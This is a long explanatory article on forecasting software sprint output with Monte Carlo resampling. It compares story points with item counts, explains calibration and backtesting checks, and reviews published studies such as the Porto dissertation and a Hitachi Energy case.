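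*Monte Carlo Simulations, Accuracy, and Unplanned Work* describes a team that needed to distinguish between types of item. On 22 March, a simulation predicted that the team would close 29 items by 9 April. It closed 36, but it didn't finish the planned work until 25 April because 34 new items, mainly bugs, had arrived in the meantime. The forecast of the total was reasonable, if somewhat low. The delay came from counting bugs as progress without including them in the work to be done. A separate history of stories would have been more useful only if bugs had taken a similar share of the team's time in the past.

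### Resampling by size class

A team that knows the sizes of the tickets in its next sprint can simulate the total effort they will need. In *Will We Make the Sprint?*, Buccigrossi gives an example with ten small tickets, five medium ones and one large one. In each run, the program draws that many past tickets of each size and adds up the time they took. The sprint forecast is the share of runs in which the total fits within the team's capacity.

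The times must measure effort, not cycle time. If two people work on separate items for the same three days, the items take six days of effort, but only three days pass. Adding cycle times would be correct only if the team worked on one item at a time.

Suppose the 18-day team has recorded small items that took 0.5, 1 or 1.5 days and large ones that took three, five or seven, all equally often within their class. The chance of finishing everything in a plan then depends on its mix:

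| Planned items | Total | Average effort | Chance of finishing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 small, 3 large | 6 | 18 days | 53% |
| 4 small, 2 large | 6 | 14 days | 96% |
| 5 small, 2 large | 7 | 15 days | 89% |
| 6 small, 2 large | 8 | 16 days | 80% |

The team is much more likely to finish the eight-item plan than the six-item plan with three large items. A forecast based on total counts would be the same for both six-item plans. This calculation assumes that the team always has exactly 18 days, so a more careful version would also sample the capacity from past sprints.

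The method requires the team to put each item in a class before work starts and to record the effort afterwards. At the company Jones and Cullum studied, each developer had to account for seven hours every working day, and the system sent alert emails from 5pm if any hours were missing. Teams often forecast from counts to avoid this kind of record-keeping. The classes are also a form of estimate, much like story points.

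The estimates can be inaccurate as long as the errors are consistent. In Jones and Cullum's data, tasks estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, while those estimated at 100 hours took 63. Resampling corrects for both errors because it draws from the actual times for each class. It also keeps the variation within a class, which can be large. In Mountain Goat Software's *Seeing How Well a Team's Story Points Align from One to Eight*, two-point stories took between 31 and 73 hours.

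Two or three size classes are probably enough for most teams. More classes would leave fewer past items in each, and large items are usually the rarest. A team that finishes two large items per sprint has only 20 of them after ten sprints.

### Setting one very large item apart

Sometimes an item is much larger than any recent one and the team can't usefully split it, as with a database migration that has to happen all at once. The team can reserve capacity for that item, forecast the other items from past counts, and report the large one separately.

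If the 18-day team reserves nine days for a migration, it has half its usual capacity for other items. If 20% of those items are large, the team has a 90% chance of finishing at least three and an 82% chance of finishing at least four, so its 85% forecast is three. A team without data on effort could resample one week instead of two.

The estimate of the reserved time is weak because the team has few comparable items to base it on. If the migration takes 13 days, only five remain, enough for about three other items on average. Forecasting with both a low and a high guess may be safer than relying on one. The team should also mark the sprint in its records, because a count of three would otherwise lower the forecasts for later sprints, which have no migration planned.

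### Items that split after work starts

Developers often discover halfway through an item that it is really two or three. Magennis points out that the plan and the history can then be in different units, because the backlog lists items before they split and throughput is the number of pieces finished afterwards. His spreadsheet therefore has inputs for a low and a high split rate, which is the number of finished items that each original item becomes.

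Suppose the dental team's 75 finished items had started as 60 cards. Its split rate would be 75/60 = 1.25, so its 85% forecast of five finished items would correspond to about four cards on the backlog. If the team selected five cards, it would be planning about six items. This average rate is only a rough guide for so few cards, because four cards could remain four items or become eight.

55 Degrees suggest forecasting a completion date from a range of item counts, to allow for items being split. In their example, each item either stays whole or splits into two or three, and they conclude that 100 items could grow by up to 30%. That would happen if about 15 items split into three and the rest stayed whole. If every item split into three, there would be 300, so a team needs to know how often its items split as well as how many pieces they can become.

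The original card can also distort the count. At the company in Jones and Cullum's study, staff recorded a large request as a placeholder, later replaced it with more precise sub-tasks, and marked the original as cancelled. A team that works this way should count the finished sub-tasks but not the placeholder, or it will count the same work twice.

The dental team can instead count only original cards, each when its last piece is finished. The plan and the history then use the same unit, and splitting a card during the sprint can't raise the count. However, original cards differ more in size than the pieces do, and a card with one small piece left counts as unfinished. If the team usually splits its items before the sprint begins, it can keep counting the pieces, because those are the items it selects for the sprint.

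## Do story points forecast better than counts?

Story points extend the idea of size classes by giving every item a number. Points should improve a sprint forecast if items differ widely in size, the mix of sizes changes from sprint to sprint, and the estimates match the effort reasonably well. If a team's items are all fairly small, points probably add little to a forecast from counts. Most of the few comparisons often cited as proof that counting works just as well did not measure forecast error.

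### The case for each method

Points let a team account for the size of items before the sprint starts. If the next items on the backlog are large, fewer of them fit into the team's usual velocity.

Mike Cohn, the founder of Mountain Goat Software and a prominent advocate of story points, also values the discussion they prompt. A guide the company updated in August 2026 describes a senior developer who expects an item to take a day and a newer colleague who expects a week. Each may be right about their own pace, so averaging the estimates would help neither. If they compare the item with one they already know, they can discuss the work instead of who will do it, and a tester may mention checks that both had missed. The guide recommends estimating only when the result will help somebody make a decision, such as whether a large feature is worth its cost.

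But Cohn doesn't use points to plan a single sprint. Mountain Goat Software's *Why I Don't Use Story Points for Sprint Planning* compares velocity to a basketball team's scoring. A team that has averaged 98 points over 41 games will probably average about 98 for the rest of the season, but it shouldn't expect to score 98 in its next game. Cohn's teams plan a sprint by breaking one item at a time into tasks, estimating the tasks in hours, and stopping when they can't commit to more. His objection applies equally to an average item count, but much less to a forecast distribution.

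The main argument for counts is that they take no extra work. Duarte (2012), in *Story Points Considered Harmful*, says that estimating the first backlog of a reasonably large project can take days. Many teams use Planning Poker, in which each member picks a number for an item and the group then discusses the differences. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) says this can be slow. But a sprint forecast needs points only for the next few items. If the dental team's six members spent five minutes on each of eight items, that would take four person-hours per sprint. Kelly (2012), in *Story points 2 of 4*, considers this time worthwhile because much of it goes into discussing design and requirements.

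Supporters of counts also argue that how long an item takes often depends more on waiting than on size. *Throughput: How fast are we going?*, a chapter from a book on team metrics, describes a team whose one-point stories took two to ten days to finish, two-point stories two to twenty days, and three-point stories six to eighteen. The chapter attributes this to too much work in progress, hidden queues and interruptions. It also mentions that Ian Carroll found a low correlation between points and elapsed time in 25 teams.

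These results show that points are a poor guide to when a single item will finish. The results are weaker evidence about velocity, because the team can work on other items while one waits five days for a tester.

### Why points and counts rise and fall together

Duarte compared the points and the number of stories that teams on several projects finished in each sprint. He reported nine correlations between the two, ranging from 0.51 to 0.92 with a median of 0.83. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. He concluded that the two totals seem to measure the same thing, so teams might as well count stories.

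But the totals would correlate even if the points meant nothing, because

total points = number of items × average points per item

Suppose the dental team had given each item its points by drawing a card from a deck with equal numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s, 5s and 8s, without reading the item first. Its first five sprints might have looked like this:

| Sprint | Items finished | Points drawn | Points per item |
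|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 30 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 17 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 36 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 39 | 3.5 |

The correlation between items and points is 0.84, although the cards contain no information about the work. Sprint 5 has the most points mainly because the team drew eleven cards, and sprint 3 has the fewest because it drew only five.

The expected correlation for points assigned at random is

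√(D / (D + k²))

where D is the dispersion index of the counts and k is the standard deviation of the points per item divided by their average. For this deck, k² is about 0.43. The dental team's dispersion index of 0.57 gives a correlation of 0.76 over the long run, and a team whose counts follow a Poisson distribution would get 0.84. Duarte's median of 0.83 is therefore about what random cards could produce.

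Accurate points could even lower the correlation. If the team with 18 days of effort per sprint gave one point to each one-day item and five to each five-day item, its velocity would stay close to 18, while its count would rise and fall with the share of small items. The two totals would be only weakly related.

Duarte also found that points and counts were about equally stable after he adjusted for sprint length. Kelly expected both results because Scrum encourages teams to keep stories small enough to finish in a sprint. He agrees that a team whose stories are about the same size can simply count them. That is a sound reason to count, but it depends on the similar sizes rather than the correlation.

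### Comparisons that seem to test forecasts

*A better way to predict project release date!* (Duarte, 2012) compares actual forecasts. Duarte took one project with 24 iterations and used the average of the first few to project the total for the whole project. Based on the first three iterations, the points forecast was 20% too high and the count forecast was 4% too low. Based on the first five, the points forecast was 13% too high and the count forecast was still 4% too low.

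One reader, Martin von Weissenberg, objected that the first three iterations were part of both the forecast and the total used to check it. Comparing the forecasts with only the other 21 iterations removes this overlap. The story point forecast, which was 20% too high for the full total, was about 24% above the average points for those 21 iterations. The count forecast was about 5% below their average count. Both methods do slightly worse on this test, but counting still does better.

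The small sample matters more than the overlap. If the project's counts varied as much as the dental team's, an average of three iterations would typically miss the long-run average by about 16%, so one forecast could easily be 20% off and the other 4% off by luck. Another reader, Ted M. Young, had data from a longer project in which points were quite accurate, and other data in which counts predicted poorly because item sizes varied widely, but he couldn't share either set.

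Duarte's percentages also suggest that his team's point scale may have drifted. Items in the first three iterations had roughly 30% more points each than later ones. If the later items had been that much smaller and the team had kept its pace, it should have finished about 30% more of them per iteration. It finished only about 5% more, so the team may have slowed down or started giving fewer points to the same work. A drifting scale doesn't affect a count, but counts have a similar problem if a team gradually splits its work into smaller items.

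The similar charts of points and counts from Thoughtworks are also weak evidence about a single sprint. The team's rule of thumb was that "every story is 4 points", and according to the article, size differences even out over longer periods. That is a reason to expect points and counts to give similar results over a three-month release, but a two-week sprint has fewer items, so size differences are less likely to cancel out.

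The largest data set comes from Rally, a tool for tracking agile work. *The Impact of Agile Quantified* (Maccherone, Smith and Dellanoce, 2013) used data from 9,629 teams. According to the chapter on throughput, Maccherone found that throughput was the best measure of productivity and predictability. He also thinks counting stories works just as well as using points, according to Java Code Geeks, a programming site.

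The Rally study can't support the first of these claims, that throughput measures productivity and predictability better than points do, because it defines both qualities by throughput. Broadcom's *The Impact of Agile. Quantified*, a later edition covering more than 50,000 teams, defines productivity as throughput divided by team size. It bases predictability on the standard deviation of throughput over three months, divided by the average for those months.

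When the study compared teams by how they estimated, those that used points without estimating tasks in hours had the best overall scores, including better predictability. They made up 10% of the sample, and only 3% of teams made no estimates. Broadcom warns that such differences don't prove causation and suggests that coaching may explain some of them. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a team will become more predictable if it stops estimating.

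### How well points match effort

Points can improve a forecast only if they contain information about effort. *On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort* (Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro, 2022) compared the points of 37,440 user stories from 37 open-source projects with their development time, or with an approximation where the actual time was missing. On average across three measures of correlation, the relationship was strong in only 7% of the projects, medium in 58% and low in 35%. Estimates were also often inconsistent within a project. Open-source projects may differ from a company team whose members work together every day, so these shares may not apply to the dental team.

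Mountain Goat Software reports more encouraging data from one company, where stories of one, two, three, five and eight points took a median of 21, 52, 64, 100 and 111 hours respectively. Stories with larger estimates typically took longer, but individual times varied widely. Three-point stories took between 11 and 117 hours, and eight-point stories took between 56 and 166.

The eight-point stories also took much less than eight times as long as the one-point stories. At these median times, 800 hours would be enough for 38 one-point stories (38 points), eight five-point stories (40 points) or seven eight-point stories (56 points). Points would give a far better forecast than counts if the company moved from one-point to five-point stories, because its velocity would hardly change while its count fell by almost 80%. Counts would do better if it moved from five-point to eight-point stories,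 because its count would fall by only one while its velocity rose by 40%.

Much recent research on story points is about predicting the points themselves. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* tests a language model that looks up relevant information before it estimates. *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025) and *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) explore comparisons in which developers decide only which of two items needs more effort. Such tools could make points easier to assign, but if a tool learns to reproduce a team's points, its estimates will also be only weakly related to effort.

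*A Capacity-Aware Parr Model for Agile Projects* (2026) comes closer to testing delivery. It fits a model to the first half of a project's sprints and compares its forecasts with the second half, for both effort and story points, with similar errors for each. Testing on later sprints is the right approach, but comparing effort with points doesn't show whether counts would have done as well.

### When points change after planning

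Teams sometimes revise an item's points after putting it in a sprint. Pasuksmit, Thongtanunam and Karunasekera (2022), in *Story points changes in agile iterative development*, examined 19,349 work items from seven open-source projects that allow this. On average, teams made such revisions to 10% of the items. Of these revisions, 57% were increases, typically of 58% to 100%.

If the revised items were originally of average size, the increases would add only about 3% to 6% to the points in an average sprint, and some decreases would offset them. The effect on a single sprint can be much larger. If each item had an independent 10% chance of revision, more than half of eight-item sprints would contain at least one revised item.

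Story points that stayed the same matched development time better than either the original or the final values of points that changed. Between 33% and 60% of the items with revised points also had changes to their written information during the sprint, compared with 9% to 17% of the other items. Scope changes were common among the revised items, so a team could reduce revisions by checking the scope before it finishes planning.

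The main danger in forecasting with points is calculating past velocity from final values while planning with the values from the start of the sprint. The past velocity will then usually be too high for the plan. A team can avoid this by recording each item's points at planning and using those values both to calculate velocity and to plan. Counts aren't affected by revised estimates, though splitting an item during the sprint has much the same effect on them.

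### How much points could narrow the forecast

The benefit of points depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from size. If points have a correlation of r with effort, they can explain at most a share r² of its variation in a straight-line prediction. For a team that finishes m items on average, the remaining variance of the count is about

m × c² × (1 − r²) + the variance from changes in capacity

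where c again measures how much the items differ in size. The table shows the resulting standard deviation for a team that averages eight items and whose capacity varies by 20% from sprint to sprint.

| Correlation of points with effort | Widely varying items (c = 1) | More uniform items (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None, or counts only | 3.2 items | 2.1 items |
| 0.3 | 3.1 items | 2.1 items |
| 0.5 | 2.9 items | 2.0 items |
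| 0.7 | 2.6 items | 1.9 items |
| 0.9 | 2.0 items | 1.7 items |

With a correlation of 0.5, points make the forecast about 10% narrower when item sizes vary widely and 6% narrower when they don't. The gain for uniform items may be smaller in practice, because estimators find it harder to tell similar items apart. Keeping items uniform helps more than estimating them fairly well. The forecast for a team with uniform items and no points has a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 2.6 for a team with varied items and a correlation of 0.7.

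Points have a disadvantage in a single sprint that the table doesn't show. If one large item finishes late, a large share of the velocity moves into the next sprint. If the dental team used the deck's average of 3.8 points per item, its velocity would average about 28 points. An eight-point story that finished a day late would lower velocity by 28%, but the count by only 13%.

Points help most when the mix of item sizes changes. When the 18-day team's share of large items rose, its old counts didn't reflect the change, but accurate points would have shown the problem before the sprint began. If four of the next seven items were large, the seven would total 23 points, more than the 18 the team can finish.

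A team can get part of this benefit without a full scale. The chapter on throughput describes Pawel Brodzinski's planning cards, which have only three values, "1", "too big" and "no clue". After switching to counts, the Thoughtworks team kept its estimation meetings because it valued the discussion, and left points on the cards to help set priorities. Kelly would keep the larger numbers for less experienced teams and teams with overbearing stakeholders, because a high number on a card is a useful warning.

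### Comparing the two methods fairly

A fair comparison would forecast each sprint using only what the team knew when the sprint began, then measure how far each method missed. Both forecasts should be in items, because a 20% error in points equals a 20% error in items only if the team had already estimated the items it finished and never revised those estimates.

To turn a points forecast into items, the team adds up the points of the next backlog items in order and stops before the total exceeds the forecast velocity. Suppose the dental team's past velocities gave an 85% forecast of 16 points, and the next items had 2, 3, 1, 5, 3 and 8 points. The first five add up to 14 and the sixth would bring the total to 22, so the forecast is five items. If the next items had 5, 3, 8 and 5 points, the forecast would be three. The count forecast would be five in both cases. Repeating the calculation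 for every past velocity gives a full forecast distribution in items.

The dental team couldn't tell from its own record whether story points forecast better than counts. An 85% forecast needs at least six sprints of history, which would leave the team only four sprints to test. The team's forecasts from counts would typically miss by about 1.7 items, so a method with 10% smaller errors would be better by only 0.17 items per sprint. If the difference between the two methods' errors had a standard deviation of one item, the team would need about 130 sprints, or five years, for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. Researchers could collect 130 sprints much faster by combining data from many teams.

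A large difference would show up sooner, and it is most likely in a team whose items vary in size and whose mix of sizes changes. If such a team already estimates in points, it can run both forecasts side by side for a few months. The dental team would have to start estimating in points just for the test, and it has little reason to do that unless its item sizes begin to vary much more.

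## How accurate are these forecasts, and how can a team check its own?

In *Monte Python Simulation*, Dan North objects that a probability means little for an event that happens only once, and this could also apply to a single sprint. If the dental team has a 90% chance of finishing at least five items and finishes four, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or this was the one sprint in ten expected to fall short. The team can check its forecasts over many sprints, but it needs more of them than most teams expect. Published studies help only indirectly, because they test forecasts of delivery dates, story points and backlog sizes. The delivery date forecasts were fairly accurate for dozens of items but much less accurate for the few that fit into a sprint.

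### From one sprint to many

North gives the example of a surgeon who knows how often an operation has succeeded. The success rate describes the surgeon's long series of operations, but the patient has only one, and either lives or dies. Options traders are like the surgeon, because their gains and losses balance out over many bets if their models are any good.

A team that forecasts every sprint can see how often its forecasts hold over many sprints, much as a surgeon sees the results of many operations. The clinics waiting for its software may be more like a patient if they care about one particular sprint, such as the last one before a new clinic opens. The probability can help them decide how much to depend on that sprint, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

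North, who accepts simulation of feature throughput under certain conditions, describes a programme of about twelve teams, several of which used simulation to forecast their delivery rates. Product managers planned their roadmaps from these forecasts and came to trust them over time. Their trust is weaker evidence than a record of how often the forecasts were right, but it came from repeated use rather than a one-off project.

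A team can check whether its forecasting method is calibrated. A method is calibrated if events it gives an 85% chance happen about 85% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

### Testing the method on past sprints

A team can check its forecasting method without waiting for new sprints by running a backtest, in which it makes a forecast from an earlier date and compares it with what happened next. Magennis tells teams to believe a forecast only if the same model could have forecast something in the past. He suggests going back six months, building the model from the first three months of data, and predicting the more recent period. For the dental team, that would mean about six sprints of history and one long forecast to check.

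A rolling backtest makes better use of the same data by forecasting each past sprint from the sprints before it. *A Capacity-Aware Parr Model for Agile Projects* uses this method to test forecasts of completion dates and combines the errors from all the forecasts. It also recommends reporting how often the outcome falls inside the forecast range.

The dental team needs at least six sprints of history for an 85% forecast, so it can test only its last four. Counting past sprints directly gives these results:

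| Sprint | Past sprints used | 85% forecast | Stated chance | Items finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 100% | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 86% | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 88% | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 89% | 8 |

The team met its forecast in three of the four sprints, which is almost no evidence for or against the method. Even if each forecast had exactly an 85% chance of being met, the team would miss at least one in four about 48% of the time. The 100% chance given for sprint 7 was more clearly wrong, because the team could have finished fewer than five items and did so in the next sprint.

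In a fair backtest, each forecast uses only what the team knew on the first day of that sprint. The team may subtract planned leave from its capacity, but not an unexpected illness. It should also use the counts it recorded at the time.

Choosing a method by its test results can also let later information into the forecasts. If the team tries ten history windows and keeps the one with the best results, part of that window's success is probably luck. The team can instead choose the window using its older sprints and then test it on newer ones. The dental team has only four sprints to test, so it would do better to pick a sensible window in advance and not change it.

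### How many successes to expect

If a team has exactly an 85% chance of reaching its forecast each sprint, it should average 17 successes in 20 sprints, but the chance of exactly 17 is only 24%. Even a perfectly calibrated method would produce 14 or fewer successes about 7% of the time, so a team with 14 has reason to look for a problem but can't be sure there is one.

A poor method can also pass this test. If the true chance of success were 70%, the team would succeed in at least 15 of 20 sprints about 42% of the time. A test of 40 sprints separates good methods from poor ones better, but takes about a year and a half with two-week sprints. Over 40 sprints, a calibrated method has about a 7% chance of producing 30 successes or fewer, compared with about 80% for a method whose true chance of success is 70%.

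An organisation can collect results faster by pooling them across teams that use the same forecasting method. The combined rate may look right even if one team's forecasts are too high and another's too low, so it is worth checking each team separately for large differences.

North doubts that people can usefully distinguish 90% from 95%, though he thinks they can probably choose between 65% and 75%. A team can't distinguish such close values from its record either. After 20 sprints, the observed success rate of an 85% forecast has a standard error of eight percentage points, and after 100 sprints the error is still 3.6 points.

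### Why whole items raise the success rate

If a team's forecasts are well calibrated, it should usually reach its 85% forecast more than 85% of the time, because forecasts are whole numbers of items and the chance of reaching one is rarely exactly 85%. The dental team's resampled weeks gave a 91% chance of finishing at least five items and an 83% chance of at least six, so its 85% forecast was five. If those chances are right, the team should finish at least five items in about 18 of 20 sprints, instead of the 17 that 85% would give.

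The excess over 85% is always smaller than the chance of finishing exactly the forecast number, so it matters most when counts are small. Suppose a team's counts follow a Poisson distribution with an average of three. The team has a 95% chance of finishing at least one item and an 80% chance of finishing at least two, so its 85% forecast is one item and the excess is 10 percentage points. For a department that averages 50 items, the excess can't be more than about four percentage points.

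A team can allow for this by recording the chance it states for each forecast and adding them up. If the dental team states a 91% chance in each of 20 sprints, it should expect 18.2 successes. If those chances were accurate, it would have 15 or fewer successes only about 3% of the time, so 15 would be a stronger warning than it first appears.

Chi2Fit publishes a longer example of 23 two-week counts. If the counts are in time order and each forecast uses at least ten past sprints, 13 sprints remain to test. Direct counting gives an 85% forecast of at least three items every time, with a stated chance between 90% and 95%. The 13 chances add up to 12.0 expected successes, and the team finished at least three items in 12 of the sprints. Anyone who expected 85% of 13, or about 11, might have concluded that the method was slightly too cautious.

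It helps to check forecasts at more than one probability level, because a method can be accurate for bad sprints but not for ordinary ones. In the same 13 sprints, the 50% forecast was four items once and five items every other time. The stated chances of meeting these forecasts add up to 7.1 expected successes, and the team had eight. The results at both levels are consistent with good calibration, although 13 sprints are too few to reveal a moderate error.

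### Scoring the whole forecast

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecast of at least zero items is always right. A team could also give the same very wide distribution for every sprint, ignoring known holidays and absences, and still be calibrated in the long run. To compare methods, a team needs a score that rewards forecasts for putting probability close to the actual count.

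The ranked probability score does this. For each number of items k, the team takes the forecast chance of finishing at least k. It subtracts 1 if it did finish at least k and 0 if it didn't, then squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares:

RPS = Σ (P(at least k) − o)²

where o is the 1 or 0 for each k. A lower score is better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. Some versions divide the sum by a constant, which doesn't change how methods rank.

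For sprint 10, the dental team had nine past sprints, and it then finished eight items. All nine had reached four items and none had reached twelve, so only the counts from five to eleven add to the score:

| At least | Forecast chance | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 89% | 1 | 0.012 |
| 6 items | 78% | 1 | 0.049 |
| 7 items | 67% | 1 | 0.111 |
| 8 items | 56% | 1 | 0.198 |
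| 9 items | 33% | 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 items | 11% | 0 | 0.012 |
| 11 items | 11% | 0 | 0.012 |

The score is 0.51. If the team had finished only four items, all seven outcomes would have been 0 and the score would have been 2.3.

A team can't improve its average score by exaggerating. If the true chance of reaching some count is p and the team states q, the expected squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if the team reaches the count, 0 if not) is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only if q equals p.

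The score also works for a forecast of a single number, where it equals the size of the miss in items. If the team predicts nine items and finishes six, the forecast is completely wrong about whether the team would reach seven, eight and nine, so it scores 3. The team can therefore easily compare a forecast distribution with a simple baseline, such as repeating the last sprint's count or using the past average rounded to a whole number.

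| Method | Dental team, sprints 7–10 | Chi2Fit's counts, sprints 11–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting past sprints directly | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| Past average, rounded | 1.75 | 1.92 |
| Last sprint's count | 3.00 | 3.62 |

Direct counting does best on both records. Repeating the last count does badly because it carries one sprint's good or bad luck into the next forecast. Direct counting's win over the average is less impressive, because a forecast distribution has a built-in advantage over a single number when outcomes vary this much.

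A stricter baseline is a forecast from another distribution. If the dental team forecasts the same four sprints with a Poisson distribution whose mean is the average of its past counts, the mean score is also 1.20. The Poisson forecast does better in the bad eighth sprint because it is wider, and slightly worse in the other three. Four sprints are too few to show which method is better, and a difference of a few hundredths isn't a good reason to change methods.

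### The Porto study of delivery dates

The most detailed test of this kind of forecast is *Lean Forecasting In Software Projects* (Miranda, 2020), a master's dissertation at the University of Porto. It used Jira records supplied by the research organisation Fraunhofer, covering 71 projects and 12,435 stories from 2013 to 2020. A shorter paper, *An analysis of Monte Carlo simulations for forecasting software projects*, followed in 2021.

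Miranda forecast dates instead of counts. His program listed the times between consecutive story completions, then added up randomly drawn gaps to estimate when a given number of stories would be finished. It repeated this 200 times, took the median as its forecast, and cut off 2.5% of results at each end to get a 95% range. This is close to a count forecast, because a team finishes at least eight items in a sprint if and only if its eighth item is done before the sprint ends.

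He chose 200 repetitions because that number gave the lowest average error in a trial, 31.4%. Four other numbers between 100 and 300 gave errors of 32.2% to 32.4%. Differences this small are probably simulation noise.

In the main test, on ten projects, the mean relative error was 32%. This figure averages the errors for every story, not just the last one. For the final dates alone, the average error was about 10%. Six of those final forecasts were too late and four too early, so there was no obvious bias. In one project, for example, the model forecast 213.5 days and the work took 204.4, an error of 4%. The study lists a 20% error for this project because the forecasts for earlier stories were further off.

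The actual date fell inside the 95% range in eight of the ten projects, and the other two missed it by a day or less. A calibrated method would miss two or more of ten projects about 9% of the time. The ranges are probably somewhat too narrow anyway, because plain resampling ignores the uncertainty about a project's true rate.

Miranda also reports that a related model predicted effort with an average error of 20%, compared with 134% for the developers' own estimates. This comparison is unfair to the developers. The data contained no record of hours worked, so Miranda reconstructed the "real" effort from the time a story spent in progress and the number of other stories its developer had open. His program multiplies the developer's average share of attention by eight hours, so even a story that took a month counts as at most one working day. The model predicted this reconstructed figure from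 its past values, whereas the developers were estimating actual work. Miranda acknowledges that the reconstruction could explain why the developers' estimates looked too high.

### Larger errors over a few stories

The errors matter most at the scale of a sprint, and there they were largest. Miranda followed one large project by forecasting 60 stories at a time from the 45 before them. In almost every block, the relative error started high and fell as more stories were finished. Four further tests, which he ran to compare his model with a commercial tool, show how wide the ranges are for a small number of stories:

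| Stories forecast | Forecast | 95% range | Actual time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 days | 0.1 to 3.2 | 3.0 days | 46% |
| 19 | 6.3 days | 2.2 to 10.2 | 7.7 days | 18% |
| 30 | 17.6 days | 9.7 to 23.2 | 11.8 days | 49% |
| 124 | 54.8 days | 41.6 to 66.5 | 56.7 days | 3% |

All four results fell inside their ranges, but the range for five stories runs from about two hours to more than three days. The error for 30 stories shows that a longer forecast can still miss badly.

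Long and short gaps between finished stories partly cancel out when there are many of them. If the gaps are independent and their standard deviation equals their average, the total time for n stories has a relative standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 35% for eight stories and 13% for 60. A better forecasting program can't remove most of the uncertainty in a sprint forecast, because it comes from variation in the sprint itself. If the study's average error of 32% applied to a count of 7.5 items, the typical miss would be 2.4 items, slightly more than the dental team's standard deviation of 2.07.

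### What the study shows about history length

Miranda also varied the amount of history from five to 70 stories. Forecasts from five or ten stories had the largest errors. Forecasts from 45 stories had the smallest errors at most distances, and those from 60 or more were somewhat worse, which he attributes to added noise. The dental team finishes 45 items in about six sprints, which is also the minimum number of sprints that theory requires for an 85% forecast.

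The figure of 45 stories is not fully reliable. The program skipped any project too short to supply both the history and the stories to forecast, so the tests with long histories used fewer and longer projects than those with short ones. Each history also began with the project's first stories, so a longer history meant forecasting a later stage of the work. These changes could explain some of the difference between the results for 45 and 60 stories. The poor results for five and ten stories are more credible, because it is hard to estimate a team's rate from so few stories.

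The study's data cleaning is a larger problem for anyone who wants to know how forecasts perform in practice. Miranda treated gaps of more than three days as outliers, to keep breaks in productivity from affecting the model. In the tests of history length and in the test that followed one project, the program removed these gaps from the stories it was trying to forecast as well as from the history. A real team can't remove future gaps from the work it is forecasting. Under this rule, the dental team would delete the empty first week of sprint 8 from its record, so a backtest would never check a forecast against a week like it.

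Cleaning reduced the project in the second of these tests from over 2,000 stories to almost 900. Long gaps alone can't explain this, because 1,100 gaps of more than three days would take over nine years and the data span less than eight. The program also skips stories without a completion date, which probably accounts for much of the rest. Either way, the cleaned data used in the test make the project look smoother than it was.

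### A good forecast and a late release

*Monte Carlo Simulations, Accuracy, and Unplanned Work* describes a team at Hitachi Energy that released late because of bugs. The team's software runs in critical infrastructure, and many customers don't want to update it often, so the team releases in large batches every few months.

The simulation forecast that the team would finish 29 items in the 18 days from 22 March to 9 April 2023, and the team finished 36. Few published comparisons cover a period this close to a two-week sprint. The team added 34 items before the release on 25 April, and 26 of them were bugs.

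To see whether the model was at fault, the team ran it again from 22 March with all 63 items, both planned and added. The model forecast a release by 26 April at 85% confidence, one day after the actual release. This shows only that the team kept up its usual rate, because nobody could have known the final number of items in March. According to the case study, however, the result shows that the forecast works accurately.

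A single result can't show whether a method is calibrated either. Suppose the method gave the team an 85% chance of finishing at least 29 items. If the true chance were only 60%, the team would still reach 29 more often than not, so finishing 36 items is consistent with either figure. Similarly, work should usually finish a little before a date forecast at 85%, but finishing a day early could just as easily be luck. The team would need results from many releases, which take months each, or from many short periods.

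Its most useful step was to forecast the incoming bugs. In a first experiment, a simulation based on how often bugs had arrived in the past predicted 36 new bugs by 25 April. With these bugs added to the planned items, the forecast finish date was 26 April. This again looks very accurate, partly because the team already knew when the release had happened and chose 25 April as the end date for that reason. The model also predicted ten more bugs than arrived, and the total came out right partly because the team had added eight items that weren't bugs.

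The team then designed a version that it could use in advance. A "dry" forecast ignores new bugs and gives 9 April. The model predicts 16 new bugs by that date, and a "wet" forecast adds them to the 29 planned items, which moves the predicted release to 17 April. This is much closer than the dry forecast but still eight days too early.

Part of the remaining error comes from stopping after one round, since more bugs arrive while the team is fixing the first 16. If finishing and arrival rates are steady, the time needed is

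days = planned items / (items finished per day − bugs arriving per day)

The wet forecast assumes that the team finishes 45 items in 26 days, or 1.73 a day. Sixteen bugs in 18 days is 0.89 a day. With these rates, the formula gives about 34 days, for a finish date of 25 April. The exact match is lucky, because the dry forecast's slightly lower rate of 1.61 items a day would give 1 May. When bugs arrive about half as fast as a team finishes work, a small change in either rate changes the date a lot.

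Other data also suggest that teams can forecast new work from simple counts. In *What is the Connection Between Issues, Bugs, and Enhancements?*, Krishna, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used four months of issue counts to predict the next month's bug reports and enhancement requests in 832 applications.

The Hitachi team had trouble recovering its old forecasts because its tool kept only the latest one, so it decided to save them from then on. A team that saves its forecast before each sprint gets a fairer test of its accuracy than a backtest would give, because nobody can adjust the method after seeing the result.

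### Sixty teams at two Dutch organisations

*Grip on software* (Helwerda, 2024), a much larger study, measures sprints in story points. It covers 3,177 sprints from 60 teams and projects at ICTU and Wigo4it, two Dutch organisations that build software for government. The study kept the most recent sprints for validation, so its models were not trained on the period they had to predict.

One model predicted how many points a team would finish by finding similar past sprints and averaging their results. At ICTU, 88.6% of its predictions were within 25% of the actual figure. When Helwerda added sprints from a second organisation, Wigo4it, the share fell to 68.2%. Accuracy at one organisation is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at another, so a team has good reason to check its own forecasts.

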